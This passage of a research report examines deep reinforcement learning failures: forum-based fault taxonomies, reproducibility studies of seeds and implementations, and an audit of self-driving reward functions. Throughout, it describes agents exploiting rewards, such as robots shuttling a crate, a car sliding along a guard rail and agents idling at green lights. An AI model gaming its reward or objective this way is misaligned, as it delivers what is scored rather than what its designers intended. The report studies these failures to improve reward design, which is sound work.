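The other authors don't mention exploits because they were writing mainly for people who implement algorithms. Achiam tells readers to test their code on standard tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where somebody else has already written the reward.

### Twenty-seven faults and no badly defined reward

Nikanjam and colleagues were the first to try to classify the faults specific to deep reinforcement learning programs. They searched Stack Overflow for questions about reinforcement learning and four popular software frameworks, and found 2,072 posts. They kept the 329 with an accepted answer and added 432 closed problem reports from the frameworks' GitHub pages, for a total of 761 artefacts.

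They then read all 761 and discarded four kinds: those that had nothing to do with fixing a bug, those about a fault in the framework itself, those about a common programming error, and those whose cause they couldn't establish. This left 47 relevant problems, about 86% of them from Stack Overflow. From these they obtained 27 faults, which they sorted into 11 types:

- Three types concern the agent's interaction with its environment, such as forgetting to reset it after an episode.
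- Two concern exploration, which may be missing or badly tuned.
- Four concern updates to the networks.
- Two concern the network's output layer.

The faults do not include a wrongly defined reward, but some can still corrupt the reward an agent receives. For example, a program that fails to advance the environment at the right moment can no longer match each reward to its step.

To check the list, the team emailed a survey to 210 people who had contributed to reinforcement learning projects or answered questions about them. Nineteen (9%) replied, eight of them researchers and eleven developers. The team asked whether they had ever encountered each type of fault, how serious it was and how hard it was to fix. Missing exploration was rated worst, with 89% of the 19 having encountered it and 63% calling it both major and hard to fix. The fewest respondents, 37%, had encountered a failure to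 advance the environment.

The survey had no question about badly defined rewards because the list had no such type. Its last question was what the list had missed, and three people raised the formulation of the problem, including evaluation metrics and the reward function. One wrote of "Problems related to defining reward systems for new environments for efficient learning." Nikanjam and colleagues set these comments aside as not directly related to faults in programs. Three of the 19 respondents is 16%, but that isn't an estimate of how many had met a bad reward. People tick a box for a familiar problem far more readily than they think of it unprompted, so a direct question might have produced a much higher figure.

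If applied faithfully, the selection rules would probably also have removed some clear reward bugs, because they were common programming errors that could occur in any software. The engineer with the crate swapped two terms in a subtraction, and a flipped sign caused OpenAI's language model to learn to write what its raters liked least.

Requiring an accepted answer may have removed more. The team examined a random sample of 207 of the 1,743 questions without one, and classed 27% of the sample as "implementation issues". These included questions about how to apply reinforcement learning to a particular problem, such as making a vehicle seek a target, which have no single right answer. At that rate, about 470 of the 1,743 would be implementation issues, more than the 329 questions the team kept. Questions about how to reward a particular robot could easily have been in this group.

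### A study that put almost a third under the reward

Thomas and colleagues reached a very different result in *muPRL* (2024). They studied 2,787 posts from GitHub and Stack Exchange, the family of question sites that includes Stack Overflow. They kept Stack Exchange posts only if they contained code. They started with the categories Nikanjam's team had published and added new ones where none fit, including one for the reward function.

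The counts in their taxonomy add up to 112 fault occurrences, of which 35 (31%) are in the reward-function category. The largest entry in that category, "suboptimal reward function", has 15 occurrences, about twice as many as any other single fault in the taxonomy. Thomas and colleagues illustrate it with four-legged robots, whose reward must encourage movement while penalising vibration and energy use. Developers struggle to choose the weights for these components, and a poor choice can greatly impair learning.

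The category mixes several kinds of problem and leaves out some reward-code faults, so the share depends on where one draws the line:

| What counts as a reward problem | Instances | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly defined, incomplete or too sparse rewards | 19 | 17% |
| The above, plus faulty normalisation or scaling | 28 | 25% |
| The above, plus a badly chosen discount factor | 35 | 31% |
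| The above, plus faulty signals for the end of an episode | 41 | 37% |

Thomas and colleagues classify the last group as problems with the environment's set-up. But a program that misses the end of an episode has the same error that Jones suspects first, because it keeps adding rewards the agent has not earned.

Two of the 19 poorly defined rewards involved potential-based shaping, the safe way of adding hints that Krakovna and colleagues had singled out. The designer assigns every position s a potential Φ(s), which is higher for better positions, and adds γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to the reward at step t. Over an episode of T steps the discounted hints add up to

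γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The second term depends only on the starting position. If the designer sets the potential of the final position to zero, the first term is also zero and the hints cannot change which behaviour is best. In these two cases the designer hadn't done this, so an agent could gain by ending the episode in a position with a high potential, whether or not it had done the task.

The counts are less reliable than they look. Two people labelled each post, and before they discussed their disagreements, their average agreement was 0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Thomas and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that rejects data below 0.667. Agreement rose to 0.926 after the labellers met to settle their differences, so they could reach a common view, but the posts often left room for more than one diagnosis.

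### Why the two studies disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If 17% of the faults in the earlier study had been poorly defined rewards, the probability of finding none among 27 would have been 0.83²⁷, or less than 1%. The results probably differ because the two teams sorted different material by different rules.

Nikanjam's team looked for errors in programs and regarded the choice of reward as part of defining the problem. Thomas and colleagues counted anything a user had to correct before training worked, including a reward that did what its author intended.

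The people asking for help also differed. Many of the faults in the earlier study, such as updating the wrong network or calculating a gradient incorrectly, are mistakes people make when writing an algorithm. Thomas and colleagues left out faults that affect only people who write their own version of an algorithm, because they were interested in users of ready-made ones. These users can't easily break the update rule, since somebody else wrote it, but they can still choose bad settings, give the agent too little information or reward the wrong thing. At least ten of the 112 faults were in how users had represented the state of the environment, a mistake that is possible mainly for people who build or adapt their own tasks.

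So the share of failures caused by the reward depended heavily on which parts of the system people wrote themselves. This fits the suspicion that Irpan's ranking, which puts local optima ahead of exploits, holds better for researchers who use ready-made tasks than for those who invent their own.

Even among users of ready-made algorithms, the share of failures caused by the reward may differ from 31%, because that figure is a share of posts and people don't post about every failure. Nobody has measured how likely people are to post about each kind of problem. Of the 112 faults, 35 were under the reward function and 77 were elsewhere. If people were half as likely to post about a reward problem as about any other, perhaps because they could fix it themselves by editing a line, the reward would be to blame for about 48% of the underlying failures. If they were twice as likely, the figure would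 be about 19%.

### Why exploits seldom reach a help forum

People usually ask for help when the return is low, as did a programmer in Nikanjam and colleagues' paper whose pole-balancing agent was missing its exploration code. When an agent exploits its reward function, the return rises instead, sometimes higher than the designer thought possible, and the programmer sees no sign of a problem.

Forum questions would give a lopsided record of the crate project from the start of this report. The robots earned nothing in ten runs with the draft that rewarded only a complete delivery, so the engineer might well have asked a forum why the robot wasn't learning, and a researcher reading the question would have recorded a sparse reward. When the robots shuttled the crate in and out of the square, they earned 25 points instead of 1. An engineer who looked only at the scores would have been delighted,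 while one who watched the robots would have understood the problem at once and rewritten the reward without asking anybody. Either way, the forum would probably have received no question about the sixteen exploits.

The records may still include exploits that weren't labelled as such. A few of the 15 suboptimal reward functions in *muPRL* could have come from people who noticed odd behaviour and asked how to prevent it. But neither study has a category for exploits, so their counts don't show how many there were. The most direct check is to watch the agent. Achiam recommends occasionally looking at videos of it, and according to PyTorch's checklist, this can reveal an exploit that the learning curves don't.

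Automatic tools built on these studies also cover reward bugs poorly. Nikanjam's team wrote a program that searches code for the types of fault they had identified. In tests on 21 faulty programs, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms, but it had no rule for checking whether the reward was right. Thomas and colleagues built a tool that plants faults so that developers can see whether their tests catch them. They proposed 15 kinds of fault and implemented eight. Of the three that affect the reward function, the tool can plant only a changed discount factor. The other two, a sparser reward and a different reward scale, need separate code for each task.

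## What do reproducibility studies show about runs that failed or succeeded?

In reproducibility studies, researchers train the same algorithm repeatedly on the same task and report every run, so they can calculate a failure rate. Posts on a help forum don't allow this because they come from people whose training went wrong and who chose to ask about it. From 2017 onwards, several groups found that identical code with identical settings could succeed with one seed and fail with another. But they scored each run by its return, so an agent that earned a high return by exploiting its reward would count as a success.

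### Ten identical runs that looked like two algorithms

Researchers usually tested a new algorithm by comparing it with an older one on a standard task. Many papers used TRPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy, or DDPG, which learns from a store of past experience, as the older algorithm. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) examined both algorithms on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner that moved along on its back in Irpan's essay.

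Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on each task with the best settings they had found, changing only the seed. They divided the ten runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. On HalfCheetah, the two averages differed so much that a reader could have taken them for results from two different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) presents the same demonstration with the same statistics (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The two papers have the same two lead authors, so this is probably a single experiment.

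Some invented numbers show how such a result can arise. Suppose five runs end with returns of 1,900, 2,000, 2,100, 2,200 and 2,300, and the other five with 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400. The group averages are 2,100 and 1,200. A t-test divides the gap between the averages by a measure of its uncertainty,

t = (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A²/5 + s_B²/5),

where m is a group's average and s² is its variance, which measures how widely its five returns are spread. Both variances are 25,000 here, so t = 900/100 = 9. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups came from the same source, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05. For these ten runs, p is about 0.00002.

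But ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so a random division has a 1 in 126 chance (0.8%) of putting the five best runs together. The test makes this look roughly 400 times rarer than it is, because it assumes that returns follow a single bell curve, and these form two clusters. Real returns often break the same assumption. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two algorithms 100 times each on 59 robot-control tasks, and about two-thirds of the sets of returns clearly departed from a bell curve.

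The HalfCheetah demonstration shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. On Hopper, the same procedure gave no significant difference (p = 0.18). Islam and colleagues say they divided the runs at random, while Irpan describes the result as one that researchers can get "with careful selection". Such selection was easy because several well-known code collections included a program that searched for the best seed.

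### How often did a run fail outright?

Irpan gives three informal failure rates, all between 25% and 30%. The first comes from the pendulum experiment, where three of his ten runs failed even with all the bugs fixed. He writes, "A 30% failure rate counts as working." If each of the ten runs had the same chance of failing, that chance could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 65%.

Irpan took his second figure, a failure rate of about 25%, from a graph in a 2016 paper about exploration. The graph summarises ten TRPO runs on HalfCheetah, and its line for the 25th percentile is close to zero, so Irpan concluded that about a quarter of the runs (two or three of the ten) had failed because of the seed alone. The reward was also sparser than usual in this experiment, which may have contributed to the failures.

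The third figure comes from the forum comment by Karpathy that Irpan quotes. Karpathy wrote that even with good tuning "you'll get a bad policy 30% of the time, just because", but he gave no count of runs. He added that he had recently needed about six weeks to get an algorithm he wrote from scratch to work 50% of the time on a range of problems.

Two sets of ten runs and a remark are weak evidence for a failure rate, especially as Irpan was looking for examples of instability. Tanaka and Mahmood provide stronger evidence. They trained PPO, a simpler successor to TRPO, 100 times on a task in which the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, and 30% of the runs failed. This puts the underlying rate between about 21% and 40%. But this is one algorithm on one task, and they chose it to show how a standard summary can hide a cluster of failures. The rate on other tasks could be much lower or higher.

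| Evidence | Task | Runs | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan's own experiment | Balancing a pendulum | 10 | 30% |
| Irpan's reading of a graph | HalfCheetah with a sparser reward | 10 | About 25% |
| Karpathy's remark | Not specified | Not counted | 30% |
| Tanaka and Mahmood | Swinging a pendulum upright | 100 | 30% |

### Settings, code and the size of the reward

Seeds were only one source of failure. Henderson and colleagues also changed the settings one at a time, usually with five runs each. A larger policy network lowered PPO's average return on HalfCheetah from 2,201 to −1,180 but raised DDPG's from 4,198 to 5,579. A researcher who borrowed a network size from a paper about another algorithm could ruin a run without any mistake in the code or the reward.

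Results also varied between implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson's team ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah, using the same network and matching as many other settings as possible, and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. The implementations differed in details that papers often leave out, such as how the value network is trained.

Reward scale is the only setting in these studies that affects the reward itself. Multiplying all rewards by 0.1 before giving them to DDPG had become common, but Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah without scaling. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG could fail to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01, though the effect varied between tasks and depended on whether the network normalised its internal signals. These failures come from bad scaling rather than a misspecified reward.

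*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined such details more closely. PPO generally earned higher returns than TRPO, and most researchers credited a new formula that limits each change to the policy. Engstrom's team noticed that the standard PPO program contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or did not mention. They built versions of both algorithms with and without such additions and trained at least 80 agents for each average below.

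| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Hopper, the additions raised PPO's score by 371 points and TRPO's by 423. Switching from TRPO to PPO raised the score by only 47 points with the additions and 99 without them. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions scored higher than PPO.

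Two of the nine additions alter the reward before the agent learns from it. One divides each reward by a running estimate of how much the discounted sum of rewards varies. The other, called clipping, limits each reward to a fixed range, such as −10 to 10.

Clipping rewards can change which behaviour is best. Suppose finishing a level is worth 50 points and picking up a coin is worth 10. If the program clips rewards at 10, the two are worth the same, and an agent that can pick up two coins in the time it takes to finish the level earns more by collecting coins. The engineer's reward function is correct, so nobody would find the problem by reading it.

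### Why papers rarely revealed the failure rate

Most papers reported too few runs for a reader to estimate how often training failed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that five or fewer runs per task had been common since researchers began training deep networks to play Atari games, and that three to ten were typical. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) states that every paper in Henderson's review used five or fewer runs, although Henderson lists three to nine for one of them.

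Researchers did few training runs mainly because they took so much computing. Training one algorithm five times on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a smaller test, in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. They trained five algorithms 100 times per game, 13,000 runs in all, then drew small samples from the results to see how much a typical paper's figures would vary. Researchers commonly summarised this test by the median score across games. The team found that a reliable median needed closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that folk wisdom held to be enough.

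Five runs are even less useful for measuring failures. If each run has a 30% chance of failing, about one team in six will see no failures in five runs, and about one in six will see at least three. Teams training the same algorithm would therefore disagree about whether it is reliable or broken.

Henderson's list also includes papers that left out their worst runs and reported only the best two, three or five. If a team trains ten agents, each with a 30% chance of failing, and reports the best five, the paper has a 95% chance of showing no failures.

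### An exploit counts as a success

All of these researchers judged a run by its return under the reward they had given the agent. This is sensible for a study of instability, because a run that earns almost nothing has plainly failed. A high return is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the agent did something the reward function scores highly.

In the crate project from the start of this report, all ten robots exploited the entry draft, and three of ten failed with the final draft. A researcher who recorded only returns would report a failure rate of 0% for the entry draft and 30% for the final draft, and would wrongly conclude that the entry draft was the better reward.

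Henderson and colleagues describe a case in which returns were misleading. In the Swimmer task, a simulated robot is supposed to swim through a fluid, but it can also earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. An agent's return rises as it learns to do this, so its learning curve looks like that of an agent learning to swim. The team noticed the difference in video replays of the trained agents, and they recommend that papers show the agent in action as well as its returns.

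The average returns on Swimmer, over five runs of each algorithm, were 214 for TRPO, 107 for PPO, 50 for ACKTR and 31 for DDPG. PPO's runs agreed closely, with a 95% interval of 101 to 118 for the average, which is a good result by the usual standards of reproducibility. However, an agent that curled up and flailed instead of swimming would have scored higher than PPO did.

Henderson's team call the flailing a local optimum, and TRPO's higher average supports this. If TRPO's agents were swimming properly, the wanted behaviour scored higher than flailing, so Swimmer is not an example of a reward exploit. Tessler's later finding about the swimming robot's planning horizon suggests one possible reason other agents did worse.

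Hopper had a similar local optimum. The robot gets a bonus for every step it survives, so it can earn about 1,000 points by staying up until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. Henderson's team found that DDPG agents converged on this strategy. TRPO averaged 2,965 points on the same task.

In both cases, the poorly behaving agents earned less than another algorithm had, which gave a careful researcher some reason to look at them. But a reward exploit can earn the highest return in the study. The researcher would then not have that reason to look, and might even treat the exploit as the run to imitate.

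The published failure rates therefore give only an upper limit on the share of runs that trained as intended. If 30% of runs end with a low return, and the intended behaviour would have earned a high one, then at most 70% trained as intended. The true share could be anywhere from 0% to 70%, because returns alone don't distinguish agents that did the task from agents that found a loophole.

These studies probably had few exploits because the researchers used standard tasks with well-tried rewards. For the same reason, even a careful review of the videos would reveal little about the rewards that engineers write for new tasks.

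### Has training become more reliable since?

In 2020, Tessler argued that agents could now find good solutions consistently. Later measurements show that some newer algorithms vary less, but the old instability persists.

In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five popular programs for PPO, including OpenAI's original. They trained each program five times on each of 56 Atari games, using the same settings, for a total of 1,400 runs. They called a run superhuman if its average score over the last 100 episodes was higher than a professional game tester's. Three of the programs reached that level in 50% of their runs, and the other two in less than 15%. Hundal's team suspect serious bugs in the two weaker programs, which would fit OpenAI's count of six buggy reimplementations in ten.

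The three stronger programs performed about equally well overall but differed significantly on nine games. Hundal's team traced part of this to episode length. OpenAI's program let a game run past 108,000 frames, while the other two stopped it there. On Atlantis, OpenAI's program averaged about 2,088,000 points, more than twice the average of either of the others. When the team imposed the same limit on all three, the average for OpenAI's program fell to about 848,000 and the significant difference disappeared. The extra points had come from longer games, but a reader who saw only the scores would have attributed them to better play.

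The shared limit removed the significant differences on three of the nine games. The team also tested two differences in how the programs corrected their networks, but neither explained the results on the other six games. Some of those six results may be due to chance, since 56 tests at the 0.05 level should produce about three false alarms. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference on Chopper Command, where OpenAI's program averaged 914 points and the others more than 5,500.

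Hundal and colleagues also repeated three of Islam's DDPG experiments on HalfCheetah with a different program, and two of the three conclusions changed:

- Islam's team had found that the largest network was clearly the best. In the repeat, a smaller one did equally well.
- Islam's team had got the highest returns without scaling the rewards. In the repeat, none of the three reward scales was better than the others.
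- The largest batch size, which is the number of stored experiences the agent learns from in each update, was the best both times.

Published advice on scaling rewards may hold only for the implementation its authors used. Hundal's team found 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable.

Tanaka and Mahmood measured how far newer algorithms have reduced the effect of the seed. They calculated the gap between a run near the worst (the 5th percentile) and one near the best (the 95th) as a percentage of the range of possible scores. On 21 robot-control tasks where all four algorithms made reasonable progress, the average gap was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC (2018), 12% for TD-MPC (2022) and 18% for TD-MPC's successor. TD-MPC learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. In ordinary supervised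 learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, the largest gap they saw was 5%.

Those averages leave out the tasks on which at least one algorithm made almost no progress. TD-MPC's results varied least, but on 17 of 48 tasks even a run close to its best scored below 200 out of 1,000. These scores may exaggerate the failures, because Tanaka and Mahmood averaged each run's score over all of training, including the early episodes, and gave TD-MPC only 500,000 steps, compared with 10 million for PPO. Some of those agents may have been learning, but slowly.

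## How many published reward functions were flawed when someone checked them?

Researchers can also check a reward function without training an agent, by working out from the formula which behaviour it favours. Knox and colleagues did this for published research on self-driving cars in a 2021 study, whose final version appeared in a journal at the end of 2022. It is the closest thing to an audit of reward functions in which the number checked is known. They found flaws in almost every reward they tested, but no published agent that had exploited its reward disastrously.

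### Nineteen papers and eight checks

The 19 papers date from 2017 to 2020. When the survey began, the team had found 13 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving at top robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, and it included all of them. The other six came from respected venues that specialise in self-driving. The sample is therefore most informative about the field's selective outlets, and it is not a random sample of driving research or of reinforcement learning.

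The published papers rarely gave enough detail to test a reward function. The team arbitrarily picked ten "focus papers" and tried to reconstruct the full reward function for each, usually by writing to the authors. Only one of the ten had fully stated its reward function, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end an episode. The patterns in these ten were so consistent that the team did not seek the same detail about the other nine.

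Knox and colleagues then applied eight "sanity checks":

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best behaviour unchanged | 13 of 19 papers used shaped rewards |
| Preference order | A worse drive that outscores a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of more crashes than people would accept | 9 of 9 rewards |
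| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour by trained agents that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | 10 of 10 rewards |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome counted twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward tuned until the agent performs well | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Details missing from the paper | 9 of 10 papers |

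The denominators differ because collisions seemed impossible in one of the ten focus tasks, and because two of the ten teams did not describe how they designed their reward.

The last three checks only raise warnings. The 2021 preprint also treated missing attributes as a warning, but the final version counts them as a flaw. The team admits that this check is very subjective. They assumed that a driving reward should cover eight things, including fuel, wear on the vehicle and the effects on people outside it. A reward function that ignores wear on a simulated car is incomplete, but few engineers would call that a bug.

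### Hints about how to drive

A reward for reaching the destination measures an outcome, while a reward for staying near the centre of the lane is a hint about how to get there. The team was confident that 13 of the 19 papers used such hints in their rewards, and thought another two arguably did. The hints included steering straight, overtaking, keeping away from other cars and not changing lanes. These are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

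Eight of the 13 were focus papers. None of the eight separated the hints from the task's own reward or discussed the known ways to shape a reward safely, and only two acknowledged shaping the reward at all. Knox and colleagues warn that a hint can speed up learning while lowering the best performance an agent can reach, in which case the designer may notice only the benefit.

The figure of 13 in 19 (68%) measures how common the risky practice of reward shaping was, not how often it did harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how shaping can leave a car stuck behind a slow vehicle, but still considers it effective in practice.

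### The crashed car and the parked car

The preference-order check requires two drives that everybody would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. People would prefer the second, so a sound reward function should give it the higher return.

It is easy to write a flawed reward function by accident. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, gives the example of a car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 point when it crashes. A car that drives all four stretches and crashes finishes with 3 points, while a car that stays parked gets none.

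Seven of the nine testable rewards preferred the crash. The table shows five of the nine, with returns that Knox and colleagues estimated from each formula:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
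| Driving round a roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Planning manoeuvres in CARLA (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |

(For the crowd task, the appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the team's later results.)

The first two rewards pass the test. The 2017 CARLA reward fails because it weights progress far more than safety. The car earns 1 point per metre, and the team calculated that in the crash it loses only 2 points for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for being wrecked. The 2020 reward fails mainly because it penalizes a parked car every second for not driving at the desired speed.

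These returns depend on assumptions about speed and route length, which the papers often left out. The team expects the overall result to hold under other reasonable assumptions. They also added up the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the agents had trained with discounting. Discounting would not help the 2017 reward, because with γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash 30 seconds away counts for only about 5% of its penalty.

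With only nine rewards, the 95% interval for the true failure rate is roughly 45% to 94%. One of the seven that failed was for a racing game, where a crash matters less, and excluding it leaves six failures out of eight. The team looked less closely at the nine other papers and thought a similar proportion would fail.

However, all nine rewards scored a safe arrival above both alternatives, so an agent that could always arrive safely would have no reason to crash. The wrong order matters when an agent can't drive perfectly and has to choose between a risky trip and no trip. The seven failures therefore don't mean that seven agents learned to crash on purpose.

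### How many crashes would a reward accept?

A reward function can rank the two drives correctly and still reward a car for driving when it crashes far too often. To measure this, Knox and colleagues asked how reliable a car must be before driving scores higher than staying parked.

Suppose a car arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Its expected return is pG_success + (1 − p)G_crash, where G is the return of each kind of drive. The reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

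G_parked = pG_success + (1 − p)G_crash,

which gives

p = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash).

At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash adds another half. If a full trip has length L, the distance per crash is

D = (p/(1 − p) + ½) × L.

For example, suppose a trip is 10 km long, a safe arrival earns 100 points, a crash loses 10 and a parked car gets 0. Then p = 10/110, or about 9%, and p/(1 − p) is 0.1. The distance per crash is 0.6 × 10 = 6 km, so driving scores at least as well as staying parked even if the car crashes about every 6 km.

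Now suppose the engineer adds points for progress, so that the car has already earned 40 by the time it crashes. The crashed drive is now worth 40 − 10 = 30 points, which is more than the parked car gets. Driving would score higher than staying parked even if the car crashed on every trip, so no value of p between 0 and 1 solves the equation. Seven of the nine published rewards gave a crashed drive more points than a parked car.

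The other two had indifference points of 0.11 km per crash for the intersection and 1.02 km for the crowd. The team estimated how far Americans aged 16 and 17 drive per police-reported crash, then assumed that being drunk raises the risk 37-fold. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk teenager. Even the strictest would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often, which implies that the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km between crashes. The human figure is rough and leaves out unreported crashes, but even a hundredfold error would not change the conclusion.

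One argument for such lenient penalties is that harsher ones might keep an agent from learning to drive. In the invented example without points for progress, the crash penalty would have to be 19,950 points for driving to beat staying parked only when the agent averaged more than 2,000 km per crash. An agent that crashed on just one trip in 100 would then average about −100 points per trip and would score higher by staying parked. Beginners crash far more often than that, so the agent might learn never to move and never get the practice it needs.

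Knox and colleagues accept that this could happen, but argue that the penalty should not stay low, because a penalty that suits a beginner is too small for a better driver. They suggest setting the true reward to reflect a level of risk that people would accept, then training with a smaller crash penalty that rises to its true value as the agent improves. They also suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well. They had not tested whether agents could learn this way, and listed it as future work. Clipping can also remove most of a severe penalty, as in Knox's example of a 1,000,000-point penalty for a collision and 1 point for arriving.

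### Why did the papers contain no disasters?

After finding so many flaws, Knox and colleagues looked for published agents that had exploited them. They saw no "blatantly catastrophic loopholes" in the literature on self-driving. They tentatively suggest that the designers had worked by trial and error, so they would have noticed a disastrous loophole and changed the reward before publishing.

The evidence for trial and error is strong, at least in this field. All eight teams that described their process started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent drove satisfactorily. Even if these eight were a random sample, the true share of teams that work this way could be as low as about two-thirds. Knox later surveyed 24 practitioners from across reinforcement learning and found the practice nearly as common.

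One of the focus papers shows such a repair. For Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the task was to teach an agent to drive in a realistic rally game. They tried a reward that earlier researchers had used in a simpler racing game, which depended only on the car's speed v and the angle α between the car and the road. The car slid along the guard rail. The rail runs parallel to the road, so the angle was right, and the reward contained no penalty for touching it. The team subtracted the distance d from the middle of the road:

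R = v(cos α − d).

In a comparison on one track, collisions fell from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre, while the average speed fell from 106 to 91 km/h.

The new reward had a milder flaw. The car always tried to stay in the middle of the track, whereas a good racing driver cuts to the inside of a bend. Jaritz and colleagues blamed this partly on the network's inability to look ahead, but the reward also encouraged it. Knox and colleagues count this behavior as a learned loophole, the only one they name among the driving papers. An audit of final rewards would miss the guard-rail problem, because the team had already fixed it.

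*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* similarly describes three odd behaviours during drafting and a final reward that worked. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), an agent controlled a simulated person and was supposed to provoke collisions with a mobile robot. With one version of the reward, the person often walked close to the robot to collect points, stepped out of its scanner's range so that the robot would start again, and repeated this until time ran out. The researchers concluded that a suitable reward could reduce or even solve the problem.

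These cases show that some reward functions were repaired, but not how many. Suppose each of the eight driving teams had tried five drafts and published the last. As many as 32 of the 40 drafts (80%) could have led to an exploit, and none of those exploits would appear in the published papers. It is also possible that no draft led to an exploit, and that the teams edited only because their agents drove badly for other reasons. The teams told the auditors how they had worked, but the audit does not report how many drafts they wrote.

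The absence of disasters among the published agents is also weak evidence that disasters were rare. If 15% of papers contained one, the chance of finding none in 19 would be 0.85¹⁹, or about 5%, so even a random sample of 19 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 15%. These papers were not a random sample, because they had passed demanding reviews. Reviewers would probably have rejected a paper whose agent circled a car park for points.

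Some exploits may also have gone unnoticed. Knox and colleagues read the papers and wrote to the authors, but did not retrain the agents. Many of the published agents collided frequently, and only three of the eight focus papers with shaped rewards reported the return. Without the return, a reader can't easily tell whether an agent crashed because it had learned badly or because the reward made crashing worthwhile.

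### What happens when someone else uses the reward?

Designers who tune a reward by trial and error remove only the loopholes they notice with the algorithm and amount of training they use. Knox and colleagues suspected that designers then train the final agent for longer than the test agents, which gives it more time to find new loopholes. They also pointed out that tuning a reward on one algorithm gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in later comparisons.

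Roach, a popular driving system from 2021, receives a reward at each step for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) retrained Roach in a newer version of the CARLA simulator, and some agents learned to wait at green lights. The lights were red most of the time, so an agent that waited through the short green phase could soon earn easy reward again for standing still. Many runs eventually stopped doing this, which suggests that it was partly a local optimum, but the final agents still slowed down as they approached a green light.

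Jaeger and colleagues describe Roach's reward as similar to one from the ten focus papers. In that focus paper, training ended an episode if the car stood still without a red light or an obstacle, which would have made waiting at a green light much less attractive. This rule was not part of the reward formula, so anyone who copied only the formula would have missed it.

Jaeger's team replaced Roach's reward with one based mainly on the percentage of the route completed. A crash ends the episode and deducts 1 point. This reward also fails the parked-car test, because a car that crashes halfway has gained about 50 points and loses only 1. The team kept the penalty small so that untrained agents would not be punished for starting to drive, a defence that the 2021 audit had criticised. But a reward that fails this test can still train a comparatively good driver. The team's agents scored slightly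 better than Roach's, 38 against 34, when each reward had the batch size that suited it. With 30 times as much training data as earlier work, their score rose to 64 on a measure that deducts points for crashes and other infractions.

### Later reviews and other fields

Later reviews of driving research reach the same general conclusion as the audit but do not repeat its counts. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the papers they reviewed add up the terms for safety, progress and comfort without a way to resolve conflicts between them. Several of the terms for distance or speed would reward a car for driving away from its destination. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls sparse or poorly shaped rewards a "pervasive limitation".

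Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, but they doubted that people could apply all of them by hand. Comparing a crash with a parked car is easy, but thinking of every bad behaviour that a reward might encourage in city traffic is much harder, and the checks won't catch a loophole that nobody thinks of.

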